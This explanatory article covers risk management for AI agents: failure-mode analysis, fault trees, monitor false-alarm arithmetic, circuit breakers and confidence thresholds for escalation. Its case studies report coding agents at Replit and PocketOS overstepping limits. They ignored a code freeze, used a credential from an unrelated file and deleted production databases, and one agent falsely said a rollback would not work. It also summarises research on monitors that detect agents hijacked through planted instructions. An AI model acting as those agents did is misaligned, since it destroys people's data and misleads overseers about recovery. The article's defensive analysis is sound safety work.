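# Risk management for AI agents: failure-mode analysis, confidence thresholds, circuit breakers and monitoring

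## The steps of risk management for an AI agent, and how a safeguard is measured

Risk management for AI agents means finding out how an agent can cause harm, putting safeguards in place, and checking that they keep working while the agent is in use. An AI agent is an AI model connected to software tools that carries out a task over several steps with limited human direction. The model is usually a large language model, the kind behind chatbots like ChatGPT. A tool call is an action the agent takes through software, such as running a command or sending a payment, and a trajectory is the full sequence of its steps and tool calls on one task. Most risk management methods come from older fields such as nuclear engineering and aviation. In *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, Gutfraind and Bier (2025) match more than a hundred of these methods to systems built on language models and note that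 many are still rare or unknown in AI.

### Why an agent's errors differ from a chatbot's

An AI agent's mistake takes effect as soon as the agent acts, whereas a chatbot's mistake has no effect until someone reads the text and acts on it. In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that an AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system, without its user's approval, to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list. The agent could not reverse that removal, according to a notice the next day from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-security and signals-intelligence agency.

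Errors also build up over the steps of a task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it finishes a 20-step task without an error about 82% of the time, and a 50-step task about 60% of the time. Real errors are rarely independent, because each step takes earlier output as its input. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five counterparts from the US, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes agents chaining tools in sequences nobody foresaw, so that a minor error grows into a major one. El Filali and Bedar conclude in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) that an evaluator has to judge an agent's behaviour over time rather than rely on one correct output.

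Some agents fail by stopping early rather than by doing damage. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) examined 596 failed runs of agents serving simulated airline and retail customers. In 66 of them (11%), the agent took a step that put the customer's goal out of reach. In the rest, it stopped early, raised no error and ended with a fluent reply. The share of runs with such a step was about 2% in retail and nearly 40% for the airline. A monitor that looks only for dangerous actions would miss most of these failures.

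### One agent through five steps

A hypothetical AI agent pays a company's invoices. It reads incoming e-mail, matches each invoice to a purchase order, looks up the supplier's bank details and schedules the transfer. Managing its risks takes five steps, which the official American and European frameworks divide and name differently.

Risk mapping comes before anyone switches the agent on. The finance manager who owns the payment process works with the engineers to write a risk register, which lists what the agent can touch, whose money and data that involves, and what could go wrong. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) contains a model register, with numbered entries such as agents gaining permissions beyond those first granted, or failures that surface late because monitoring shows too little. The six agencies' guidance includes a scenario close to the invoice agent,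 in which a company gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, e-mail and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow gains all of that access and can approve payments without triggering an alert. The finance manager can use the register straight away to take away tools the agent never needs, such as one for changing suppliers' bank details.

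Failure-mode analysis then goes through the map line by line. A failure mode is one specific way in which a component or step can go wrong. The usual tool is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a worksheet method that lists failure modes with their causes and effects and ranks them. The invoice agent might pay the same invoice twice, misplace a decimal point, report a payment as made when the bank rejected it, or send money to the account number on a forged invoice. *AgentDoG* (2026), a taxonomy of agent failures, has general names for some of these, including spending money without sufficient confirmation and trusting a tool's output without validating it. A clerk who has paid invoices for years is probably more useful at this stage than another engineer. The engineers then work through the failure modes in ranked order, starting at the top.

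Ranking needs some notion of size. Risk analysts usually multiply how often each event happens in a year (f) by what it costs (c), and add up the results:

R = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + … 

Suppose an agent makes 20 duplicate payments a year at $2,000 each and sends one $60,000 transfer to a fraudster every two years. Before any money is recovered, duplicates lose $40,000 a year and fraud loses $30,000, so duplicates rank first. If suppliers return nine duplicates in ten and fraudsters return nothing, the loss from duplicates falls to $4,000 and fraud ranks first. This is why the six agencies want organisations to classify an agent's actions by reversibility as well as by impact and likelihood. The least reliable input is the frequency, f. Gutfraind and Bier argue that for systems built on language models nobody can list all the possible events or put reliable probabilities on them, and they recommend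 qualitative methods until data is available.

The third step is to choose safeguards. The company doesn't need one for every line of the worksheet, because reducing a risk is only one option. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) also lists avoiding it, transferring it and accepting it. For example, the company could avoid a risk by never letting the agent pay new suppliers, or transfer it by having an insurer carry the loss. To reduce a risk, the company can choose from four kinds of safeguard.

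Some safeguards prevent the harmful action. An action gate, a check that allows or blocks a proposed tool call before it runs, can block any transfer that lacks a matching purchase order. Escalation, which hands a decision from the agent to a person, also prevents harm as long as the payment is held until that person decides. The six agencies say that designers or operators must decide when an action needs human approval, and must not delegate that decision to the agent.

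Detecting harm is the job of a monitor, a program or model that reviews the agent's behaviour and raises alerts. An alert by itself does nothing about the money. To stop the agent the company needs something like a circuit breaker, a rule that halts activity automatically when a measured signal crosses a preset limit. If the day's transfers reach three times their usual total, say, payments cease until a person restarts them. Some harm gets through by design, because the signal has to move first. (In AI research the term has another meaning, which is not the one intended for agents' payments or for trading halts. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) presents a method that alters a model's internal representations in order to interrupt harmful output. The risk manager's breaker leaves the model alone and cuts off its tools.)

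Safeguards that limit harm work even when nobody has noticed a problem. If the agent pays from an account holding one day's normal spending, it can't lose more than that before someone tops up the account.

Engineers build all this, and the finance manager formally accepts the remaining risk. The six agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which rules out starting with an agent that pays suppliers on its own. They also recommend deploying agents in phases, so the invoice agent might spend its first months drafting payments that a clerk releases.

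Live monitoring starts with the first real invoice. It produces alerts and logs that somebody on duty has to act on, ideally a person who may halt the agent without asking anyone. A July notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) lists alerts and logs alongside a mechanism for interrupting the agent. The logs also provide actual frequencies to replace the guesses in the worksheet.

Periodic reassessment repeats the exercise using those numbers. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) warns that updates to the model, the tools or the code can make an assessment obsolete shortly after its completion. For example, the model's supplier might release a version that reads decimal commas differently, which would change how the invoice agent behaves even though nobody at the company had touched it. A new model should therefore trigger a reassessment even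 if none is scheduled. After each reassessment, the register is revised and the finance manager decides whether to widen the agent's permissions, leave them as they are, or take some back. El Filali and Bedar separate two activities that inform this decision. Risk assessment sets out in advance which harms matter and how much of each is acceptable, while evaluation tests how often they occur. Without the tests, they write, risk stays "largely declarative and symbolic".

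### The measures of a safeguard

The detection rate is the share of real failures that a safeguard catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Neither is informative alone, since a monitor that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. When Naagarajan and Streif asked a language model to judge whether each of their 660 agent runs had succeeded, it labeled 99% of them failures. Because 596 runs had failed, labeling every run a failure would have been right 90% of the time without distinguishing failed runs from successful ones.

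Monitoring coverage is the share of agent activity that a monitor reviews. It is easy to overestimate because tools may do part of an agent's work outside the monitored software. Detection delay is the time between a failure and its discovery. If the company's bank sends transfers at five o'clock, a clerk who reads an alert at four can stop a mistaken transfer, but one who reads it the next morning is too late. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place. It consists of the failures that get past them, weighted by cost, plus those that someone discovers too late.

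A false-alarm rate should also state its unit, such as per action or per run. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate per action will flag about 18% of harmless 20-action runs at least once, if its errors are independent. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) reports results for a data-leak detector with a nominal flag rate of 5% per tool call. It flagged 59% of episodes at least once, less than the roughly 69% expected from independent flags, because flags cluster. A company that sends each flagged call to a reviewer can estimate the reviewers' workload from the 5% rate, but one that halts the whole run at any flag would halt more than half of its runs.

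### When harm is rare

Suppose the invoice agent and similar agents across a large firm take 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate reviews every action. It catches 9 of the harmful actions and also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its 109 or so daily alerts are real. At five minutes per alert, a person would need about nine hours to check a day's alerts.

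In general, if π is the share of actions that are harmful, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are real = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

When π is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, and the quality of the alerts depends almost entirely on F. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) works this out for computer break-ins, assuming a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even with perfect detection, the false-alarm rate had to fall to about 1 in 100,000 before two thirds of the alarms were real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of the alarms were real.

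The table varies the worked example, including what happens when the monitor reviews only half the traffic.

| Monitor | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews everything, D = 90%, F = 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% | 1 |
| Detection rate raised to 100% | 10 | 100 | 9% | 0 |
| False-alarm rate cut to 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% | 1 |
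| Reviews a random half | 4.5 | 50 | 8% | 5.5 |
| Reviews the half with 9 of the 10 harmful actions | 8.1 | 50 | 14% | 1.9 |
| Reviews the half with 1 of the 10 | 0.9 | 50 | 2% | 9.1 |

When the monitor covers a random half of the actions, its alerts look as good as before, and the clerk who reads them would notice only that there are fewer. But the chance of catching a given harmful action is now coverage times detection rate, 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. If each harmful action costs $2,000 and every real alert leads to action in time, residual risk rises from $2,000 a day to $11,000. The last two rows show how much depends on which half the monitor covers. Covering only the payments is a sensible way to reduce monitoring, but covering only the calendar entries would be nearly worthless.

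The 1% false-alarm rate in this example is optimistic. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors on recorded sessions, some of which an attacker had hijacked by planting instructions in the data the agent read. One detector, a statistical model based on which tools an agent calls and how it behaves, did respectably on the usual measure, scoring the hijacked session higher than the harmless one in 88% of pairs. At its working threshold, it caught 77% of hijacked sessions and flagged 19% of harmless ones. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, it would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, the rate in the invoice example, about one alert in 250 would be real.

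They also ran a published monitor, AlignmentCheck, on Claude Sonnet 5.5. It flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions on one benchmark and 31% on another, partly because the second includes harmless sessions that are hard to tell from attacks. A false-alarm rate therefore depends on both the monitor and its traffic, so a company has to measure it on its own traffic. Published precision figures transfer even less well, because precision also depends on how common attacks are. In the eleven earlier evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases.

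False alarms take time to review, and Axelsson expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would learn to ignore all alarms, even with time to investigate each one. Naagarajan and Streif suggest using such monitors to rank runs for human review, which helps if real failures rank near the top. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that true and false alarms often receive similar scores from the same monitor, so the ranking may not separate them well.

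Adding a second, different monitor can remove most of the false alarms. If it reviews only the first monitor's 109 alerts, with the same 90% and 1% rates, about 9 alerts a day remain, of which 8 are real. However, the two monitors together miss nearly two harmful actions a day, up from one. These figures assume that the monitors make errors for unrelated reasons. If both wrongly flag the same unusual but legitimate invoices, most of the false alarms will remain after the second check.

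## Coding agents that deleted production databases, analysed by failure mode

A coding agent writes and changes software on a developer's behalf. It usually works through a command line and can often reach the software's databases. The production database holds live customer records. Careful developers keep it separate from the copies they use for development and staging, which is a test version of the live system. In July 2025 and again in April 2026, an agent deleted a production database that nobody had asked it to touch. People recovered the data both times.

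### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a platform where people build apps by describing them to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, spent nine days using it to build an app around a database of business contacts. He had told the agent to freeze the code, meaning it should change nothing. According to SaaStr's own account, he warned it eleven times in capital letters.

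The freeze existed only as text in a conversation, and according to SaaStr nobody could have enforced one on Replit at the time. The agent also had direct access to the live data. The app used a single database for testing and production, which SaaStr had not realised. When some queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that wiped the records of 1,206 executives and roughly 1,200 companies. Lemkin discovered the loss on the ninth day, according to Tom's Hardware.

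Fortune (2025) reported that the agent, when asked what had happened, replied that it had panicked. This explanation deserves little weight, because a language model asked for its reasons writes a plausible answer whether or not that answer describes what went on inside it. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, would not work. Replit's introductory documentation, which The Stack quotes, already described a rollback that covered database changes. Neon, which supplied Replit's databases at the time, had described checkpoints that saved both code and data.

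Accounts differ on who restored the records. Fortune says Lemkin did it manually, while a Fast Company passage in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. SaaStr writes that the agent's false claim nearly prevented the recovery. Lemkin told Fortune he would now challenge such a claim instead of relying on it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded within days. NDTV reported that he offered a refund and promised a post-mortem. He also announced separate databases for development and production, better rollback, and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making any. Replit gave the agent access to the company's internal documentation so it could describe the recovery options correctly. SaaStr welcomed most of these changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

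According to Replit's documentation, the agent now cannot modify the production database, and for most apps it can read live data only through a read-only copy. Customers have seven days to recover a production database they removed by mistake, and they can restore one to a chosen moment. The agent can still affect live data indirectly. If it changes the structure of the development database, for example by deleting a column, Replit makes the same change in production when the user publishes the app. Replit first flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. If the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm the rename when asked, the data in that column is lost.

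### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, its agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment. PocketOS's founder describes the incident in a post on X (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

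The agent found that a credential did not match and tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. It needed an access token for Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token gave access to everything in the account. The agent deleted the production volume with one request, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

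Written rules failed here, as they did at Replit. Crane blames both Cursor's built-in instructions and his own project's rules, and he prints a reply in which the agent quotes a rule against destructive commands and admits to breaking it. As quoted, though, the rule forbids destructive *git* commands. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a volume at a hosting company doesn't involve it. The agent may have violated the rule's intent but not its wording, which is a good reason not to rely on a list of forbidden commands alone.

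The volume's backups were deleted with it, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental counters where staff had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and e-mails. Some newer clients were missing from the restored database but remained in the payment system, which kept billing them.

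Railway published its own account a few days later (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*), which contradicts Crane's on two points. Crane writes that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab lists narrower types, down to a token for one environment of one project, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make the difference obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. The accounts also differ on backups. The deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable, but Railway keeps offsite copies for disasters whether or not the customer has set up any backups.

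Railway restored the data on the Sunday. Its chief executive told ABC News that this took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact, and Crane confirmed it (Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Crane said he had noticed the deletion and alerted Railway within ten minutes, but the deletion was already complete, so quick detection did not prevent it. Most of the damage came from the day and a half when nobody could tell him whether the data could be recovered.

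Railway already gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo it, but the API that the agent used had no such delay. Railway added one within a week (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026) and now delays the deletion of backups too. It has also blocked AI agents from running at least one command, which deletes files on a volume. Crane had asked for more, including a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete alone, such as a code sent by text message.

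### Filling in a worksheet

FMEA, the worksheet method from the invoice example, is meant to find such weaknesses before an incident does. A small team that knows the system, say two developers, whoever runs the databases and someone from customer support, works through it in a fixed order:

1. List the steps of the agent's work: reading the task, obtaining credentials, running commands, changing databases, reporting the result.
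2. For each step, write down its failure modes. Each becomes a row of the worksheet.
3. For each row, add the effect on customers or the business, and the likely causes.
4. Note the safeguards that already exist.
5. Rate severity, occurrence and detection difficulty from 1 to 10.
6. Multiply the three ratings to get the risk priority number (RPN), and sort the rows.
7. Choose safeguards for the rows at the top, then rate those rows again.

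Severity (S) measures how bad the effect would be, and occurrence (O) measures how often the failure is likely to happen. The detection rating (D) is higher when the failure is harder to detect. A 1 means existing checks would almost certainly catch the failure in time, and a 10 means they would almost certainly miss it. The RPN is S × O × D, so it lies between 1 and 1,000.

The illustrative ratings below describe a hypothetical agent with roughly the same access as the PocketOS agent, before and after its owner adds three safeguards: separate credentials for staging and production, backups that the agent's credentials cannot delete, and human approval for destructive commands.

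| Failure mode | Effect | Before: S × O × D | RPN | After: S × O × D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a credential issued for another purpose | Agent can change systems outside its task | 9 × 4 × 8 | 288 | 5 × 2 × 6 | 60 |
| Deletes a production volume, taking it for a staging one | Live data is lost for good | 10 × 3 × 9 | 270 | 6 × 1 × 3 | 18 |
| Reports that deleted data cannot be recovered | People give up on data they could restore | 8 × 5 × 6 | 240 | 8 × 5 × 3 | 120 |
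| Changes live code or data during a freeze | App breaks, recent records are lost | 7 × 6 × 5 | 210 | 5 × 2 × 3 | 30 |
| Drops a column in a structural change that a person approves | One kind of record disappears | 8 × 3 × 5 | 120 | 5 × 3 × 4 | 60 |

Each safeguard works mainly on one of the three ratings. Separate credentials lower occurrence, because an agent whose token opens only the staging environment is unlikely to be able to delete a production volume. Protected backups lower severity, because they turn a permanent loss into hours of downtime. Many FMEA teams refuse to lower a severity rating after adding a safeguard, which is right if the safeguard only makes the failure rarer, but not if it reduces the damage, as a backup does.

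Approval lowers the detection rating because a person sees the command before it runs. The lower rating applies only if that person reads the command and the tool doesn't approve it automatically, as some coding agents can. In the last row, the rating improves only from 5 to 4 because a reviewer may miss a line that drops a column when a structural change also contains dozens of harmless lines.

The false report about recovery ends up with the highest RPN. None of the three safeguards stops an agent from making false statements, and the small improvement in detection assumes that the company has a written restore procedure that someone follows without consulting the agent. At Replit, this failure nearly turned a recoverable loss into a permanent one. A team that considered only commands would probably have left this row out.

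### What the RPN hides

Suppose one failure mode is rated 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detection, and another is rated 3, 4 and 5. Multiplying the ratings gives both a risk priority number (RPN) of 60. The first might be the permanent loss of every customer's records, which is rare and fairly easy to catch. The second might be an agent leaving temporary files behind. A worksheet sorted by RPN ranks them equally, even though the first is more urgent.

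The ratings are ranks, so multiplying them doesn't produce a true measurement, even though the result looks like one. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, and moving from 2 to 3 in occurrence might mean a tenfold increase in frequency or a small one. The 1,000 possible combinations of three ratings give only 120 different products, and 24 of the combinations come to exactly 60.

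Multiplying the ratings also magnifies small disagreements between raters. Two teams may agree entirely about how the agent works, but if one rates a failure mode 4 on all three scales and the other rates it 6, their RPNs are 64 and 216. If RPNs above 100 require action, only the second team would build a safeguard.

A company can reduce this disagreement by writing down what each rating means before anyone uses it. For example, severity 10 could mean a permanent loss of customer data, and occurrence 5 about one case in a thousand tasks. Shared definitions helped in an unrelated task for *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026), in which two annotators separately judged which software projects counted as agentic. Their agreement on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, rose from 0.32 to 0.83 after they discussed their differences and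 refined the criteria. Rating a failure that hasn't happened yet is harder than classifying an existing project, so an FMEA team that doesn't define its ratings shouldn't expect to reach even 0.32.

Severity-first ranking breaks the tie at 60. The team sorts the rows by severity, then by occurrence, then by detection. Many teams add a rule that any row with a severity of 9 or 10 needs a safeguard or a named manager's written acceptance, whatever its RPN. In 2019, the American and German car industry associations replaced the RPN in their joint FMEA handbook with a table of action priorities that gives severity the most weight. The same ordering is useful for live alerts when reviewers can't read all of them.

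In the worksheet above, ranking by severity first moves the deletion of a production volume from second place to first. The ranking changes more once the safeguards are in place. The deletion then comes last by RPN, with a score of 18, and a busy team might drop it from the next review, but it comes second by severity, behind the false report about recovery. The higher ranking seems right, because the low RPN depends entirely on the credentials staying separate and the backups staying protected. PocketOS, for example, had mistakenly believed that its token could only manage domains.

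Sorting by severity has its own drawback. When many of a system's failures could be catastrophic, most rows get a severity rating of 9 or 10. Their order then depends mainly on occurrence, the least reliable rating for a new agent.

### Where the lists of failure modes come from

A worksheet can rank only the failures that somebody has thought of, so teams often start from a published list, and these lists draw on quite different evidence. Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to test them, published a taxonomy in 2025 based on those attacks and on interviews with practitioners. It separates failures that are new with agents from older ones that agents make worse, and security failures from safety failures. Such a list covers attacks well, but no attacker was involved when agents deleted the production databases at Replit and PocketOS.

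Cemri and colleagues developed MAST, also from 2025, by studying about 150 trajectories from systems in which several agents work together. They sorted the failures into 14 modes under three headings: system design, misalignment between agents, and the checking of results. Shah and colleagues object that MAST doesn't connect failures to the parts of the software where they arise, which engineers need to know to fix them.

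For their own study, they searched GitHub for popular agent projects and kept 40 written in Python. They collected closed bug reports and accepted fixes from these projects, then filtered out feature requests and user mistakes, first with keywords and then with a language model, GPT-4.1. On 68 items that people had labelled, the model was right 83% of the time and found 97% of the real bugs. The filtering left 13,602 items. They drew a random sample of 385, in proportion to the types of project, and two of them read every item, discussing difficult cases after each batch of 25.

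The result is a taxonomy of 34 fault types. The most common root causes were mismatched data formats (28.0% of faults), typically where a model's output did not fit the format a conventional program required, and changes in other software the agent depended on (21.9%). Shah and colleagues then asked 145 practitioners to rate how relevant each fault type was to their work. The average rating was 3.97 out of 5, and 83.8% of respondents said the taxonomy covered the faults they had encountered. Some said it lacked failures where the software runs without errors but does the wrong thing, and failures of coordination between agents.

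Developers reported these faults and then fixed them in the code, which matters to someone filling in a worksheet. The PocketOS incident began with a similar fault, a credential mismatch, but no bug caused the deletion that followed. The agent sent a valid request, and Railway's interface carried it out as designed. A search of closed bug reports would probably miss the deletion, although it did far more damage than most bugs.

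The percentages shouldn't go straight into the occurrence column either, because they give the share of reported faults with a given cause, and an occurrence rating requires the number of failures per task. Only 37 of the 385 faults came from finished applications, while 234 came from frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build agents. The margin of error is about 5 percentage points for the whole sample, but it would be about 16 for the 37 application faults alone.

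Together, the lists are good prompts for the second step of an FMEA. For example, an analyst could use AgentDoG's entry on trusting a tool's output without validating it to ask what the agent does when a query unexpectedly returns nothing. Replit's agent deleted the database after getting such a result.

### When several things go wrong together

FMEA assesses failures one at a time, which is a serious weakness when it is applied to agents. On the morning of 24 April, a PocketOS token with more access than it needed was stored in a file. Railway's interface deleted volumes immediately, and deleting a volume also removed its visible backups. Each of these problems would have had its own row in the analysis, and a reasonable team might have given each a middling score. The loss required all four, along with an agent prone to improvising.

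A fault tree handles combinations of causes better. It starts from the unwanted event and works backwards to its causes. The engineer joins causes with an AND gate if all of them must occur, and with an OR gate if any one is enough. For the permanent loss of a production database, the top gate could be an AND gate with four inputs: the agent sends a deletion request, its token permits the deletion, nobody can undo the deletion in time, and no separate backup survives. An OR gate under the second input would list the ways the agent might get such a token.

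If the inputs are independent, their probabilities multiply. For example, suppose the agent has a 2% chance each year of sending a request to delete the database, a 50% chance of holding a token with enough access, deletion is always immediate, and the backups fail 5% of the time. The chance of permanent loss in a year is then 0.02 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000. Adding a 48-hour undo period that people miss one time in ten reduces that to 1 in 20,000.

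Now suppose the request that deletes the data also deletes every backup. The fourth input is no longer independent, because it happens whenever the first three do. Without the undo period, the chance of permanent loss rises from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 100. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. Crane believed he was looking at one, and he was effectively right about the backups he could see. Railway's offsite copies were the only input of the tree that did not fail.

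An analyst using a fault tree still has to name the parts that failed, and at PocketOS it is debatable whether any part failed in the ordinary sense. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats accidents as control problems instead. The analyst maps who or what controls each process, which commands each controller can give and what feedback it receives. The analyst then asks whether each command could cause harm if the controller doesn't give it, if it gives it in the wrong circumstances, if it gives it too early, too late or out of order, or if it stops it too soon or continues it too long.

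In the PocketOS case, the command is "delete this volume", which is dangerous when the volume belongs to production and the agent is working on staging. The analyst then asks what would show the agent which environment the volume belongs to. Crane's account suggests that nothing did, because the interface accepted the volume's identifier without naming the environment or asking for confirmation. STPA identifies this gap even though the interface, the token and the model all worked as designed. The remedy is to change the feedback, for example by having the interface display "this volume serves a live database" and wait for confirmation.

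The same drawing for Replit would show Lemkin's command to freeze the code as a message to the agent, with no line to the database. The database would have accepted changes regardless of the message. The drawing would also show that Lemkin's information about recovery came from the agent whose actions he was trying to reverse.

STPA does not produce numbers. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, make this complaint about structural methods in general: they explain how a failure comes about but stop before estimating how much risk remains. Quantitative methods, they add, usually treat everything between the threat and the loss as a black box. Their proposal is to describe a failure as a path through the layers of a system, such as data, computation and action, and then to score the whole path:

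risk = (F × R × E × S × A) / K

F is how often the threat arises, R how easily it can reach the system, E how easy it is to exploit, S the severity of the final outcome and A how far the damage spreads along the way. K, the effect of the safeguards, is the probability of a catastrophe without them divided by the probability with them, both within a fixed period. If safeguards reduce that probability from 20% to 2%, K is 10 and the risk falls to a tenth.

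K is the most useful part of the formula because it applies to a particular path. A safeguard elsewhere in the system leaves K at 1. Railway's website had a 48-hour undo period, so a company that listed its safeguards before April 2026 could have recorded deletion as reversible. But the agent used the programming interface, which had no undo period, so the website's safeguard left K at 1 for that path.

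The numerator has the same problem as the RPN, with two more factors. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that their scores use default parameter values, are not calibrated to money or physical damage, and serve only for comparison. In one of their two examples, a warehouse robot has to stop in time to avoid a collision, and they give it a residual risk of 2,563,283, with no unit. The K in the same example is 1.527, which means the safeguards cut the chance of a catastrophe within three quarters of a second by about a third. This figure has a clear meaning, but it comes from a simulation with assumed rates, and nobody has compared it with real robots.

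A company could measure K for its own coding agent without the rest of the formula. It would copy its systems into an isolated test environment, give the agent a task with a mismatched credential, and count how often the agent deletes something important with and without the safeguard. If the agent did so in 40 of 1,000 runs without the safeguard and 4 of 1,000 with it, K would be about 10. If 1,000 runs with the safeguard produced no deletions, the company could be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000. An agent that met such a credential problem ten times a day might still delete something every few weeks.

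## Confidence thresholds for handing a decision to a person

An agent gets little work done if a person must approve every action. A confidence gate asks for approval only in doubtful cases. The agent proceeds if its estimated chance of being right exceeds a threshold, and otherwise it hands the case to a person. For example, an online shop might have an agent that reads a customer's refund request, looks up the order, checks the returns policy, and then pays or refuses. The shop needs a threshold and a reliable confidence score to compare with it, and the score is much harder to get.

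### The break-even confidence

Let p be the chance that the agent's decision is right, L the cost of a wrong decision and c the cost of a review. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If a person reviews the case and catches any error, the cost is c, whatever the agent had decided. Acting alone is cheaper when

(1 − p)L < c, that is, when p > 1 − c/L

If a wrong action loses $100 (L) and a review costs $5 (c), the threshold is 0.95. When the agent's probability of being right (p) is 0.97, letting it act alone costs $3 on average, $2 less than a review. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that no other threshold has a lower expected cost if the score is accurate, and that the cost rises with any consistent bias in the score.

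Suppose the agent is right on only 85% of the cases it rates 0.97. These cases still pass the gate, but errors cost the shop an average of $15 per refund, while a review costs $5. On 1,000 such refunds the shop loses $15,000 to errors, but a forecast based on the agent's scores would have put the loss at $3,000.

The threshold should vary from case to case because L does. It is 0.75 for a wrong $20 refund and 0.995 for a wrong $1,000 refund. If reviewers catch only a share r of the errors, the threshold becomes 1 − c/(rL), so for a $100 error it drops from 0.95 to 0.90 when reviewers miss half of the errors. The cost c also rises when cases arrive faster than people can handle them, as when many Waymo vehicles sent requests for help at once during a power failure in San Francisco.

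Ordinary software should do this comparison, because models do it erratically. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions taken from human records, such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations, and told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be. Each model then chose whether to act or escalate. GPT-5-mini was equally likely to do either when the accuracy was about 53%, while for GPT-5-nano, from the same family, that point was 91%. When the penalty for an error was four times that for an escalation, which puts the threshold at 75%, GPT-5-mini made the choice with the lower expected penalty 65% of the time. Telling it about the penalties and giving it more time to reason raised this to 87%.

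A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, was also trained to work out the expected cost before choosing. It then chose correctly almost every time when the prompt gave the accuracy, but only about 84% of the time when it had to estimate the accuracy itself, which suggests that estimating the accuracy is harder than calculating the cost.

### Where the score comes from

Asking an agent for a confidence score takes less computation than other ways of getting one, because it adds only a few words to the output. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, one of several 2026 papers that use this method, includes a prompt that makes a simulated customer-support agent attach a number between 0 and 1 to every action.

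Token probabilities also take almost no extra computation. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and assigns each a probability as it goes, so software can average these probabilities (usually their logarithms) over the answer. However, some providers don't release them, and they measure how predictable the wording was, which is only loosely related to whether the refund was due.

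A third source is agreement. The shop runs the same request ten times and counts how often the agent reaches the same decision. This costs about ten times as much, and the trial runs need a copy of the payment system so that the agent doesn't pay ten refunds. If the agent misreads the returns policy the same way every time, all ten runs agree on the wrong answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes this weakness in methods based on agreement.

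The last option is a separate predictor, a small model trained on past cases that people or software have marked right or wrong. The main expense is marking those cases. The best predictors also use the language model's internal numbers, which companies that sell access to a model usually don't share.

*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compared most of these on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, leaving out agreement because of its cost. The model answered 10,705 questions, nearly all of them about a passage it had been given, and got 81% right. The second column below shows how often a score ranked a right answer above a wrong one, where 50% is chance. The last two columns show what share of answers a gate could release while keeping the released answers 95% accurate.

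| Score | Right ranked above wrong | Released at 95% accuracy | Released at 95% accuracy, six unfamiliar question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor reading the model's internal state | 88% | 62.1% | 20.7% |
| Predictor reading only text (best of three) | 80% | 22.7% | 0.4% |
| Token probabilities | 80% | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| Second call asking the model to judge the answer | 72% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Stated confidence | 57% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

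The last column overstates how well the thresholds work, because Alves and Vermeersch chose them on the same answers they then scored. When they left the best predictor's threshold at 0.5, the accuracy of the answers above it fell from 95% on familiar questions to 88% on unfamiliar ones. The model was also less accurate overall on the unfamiliar questions, getting 65% of them right.
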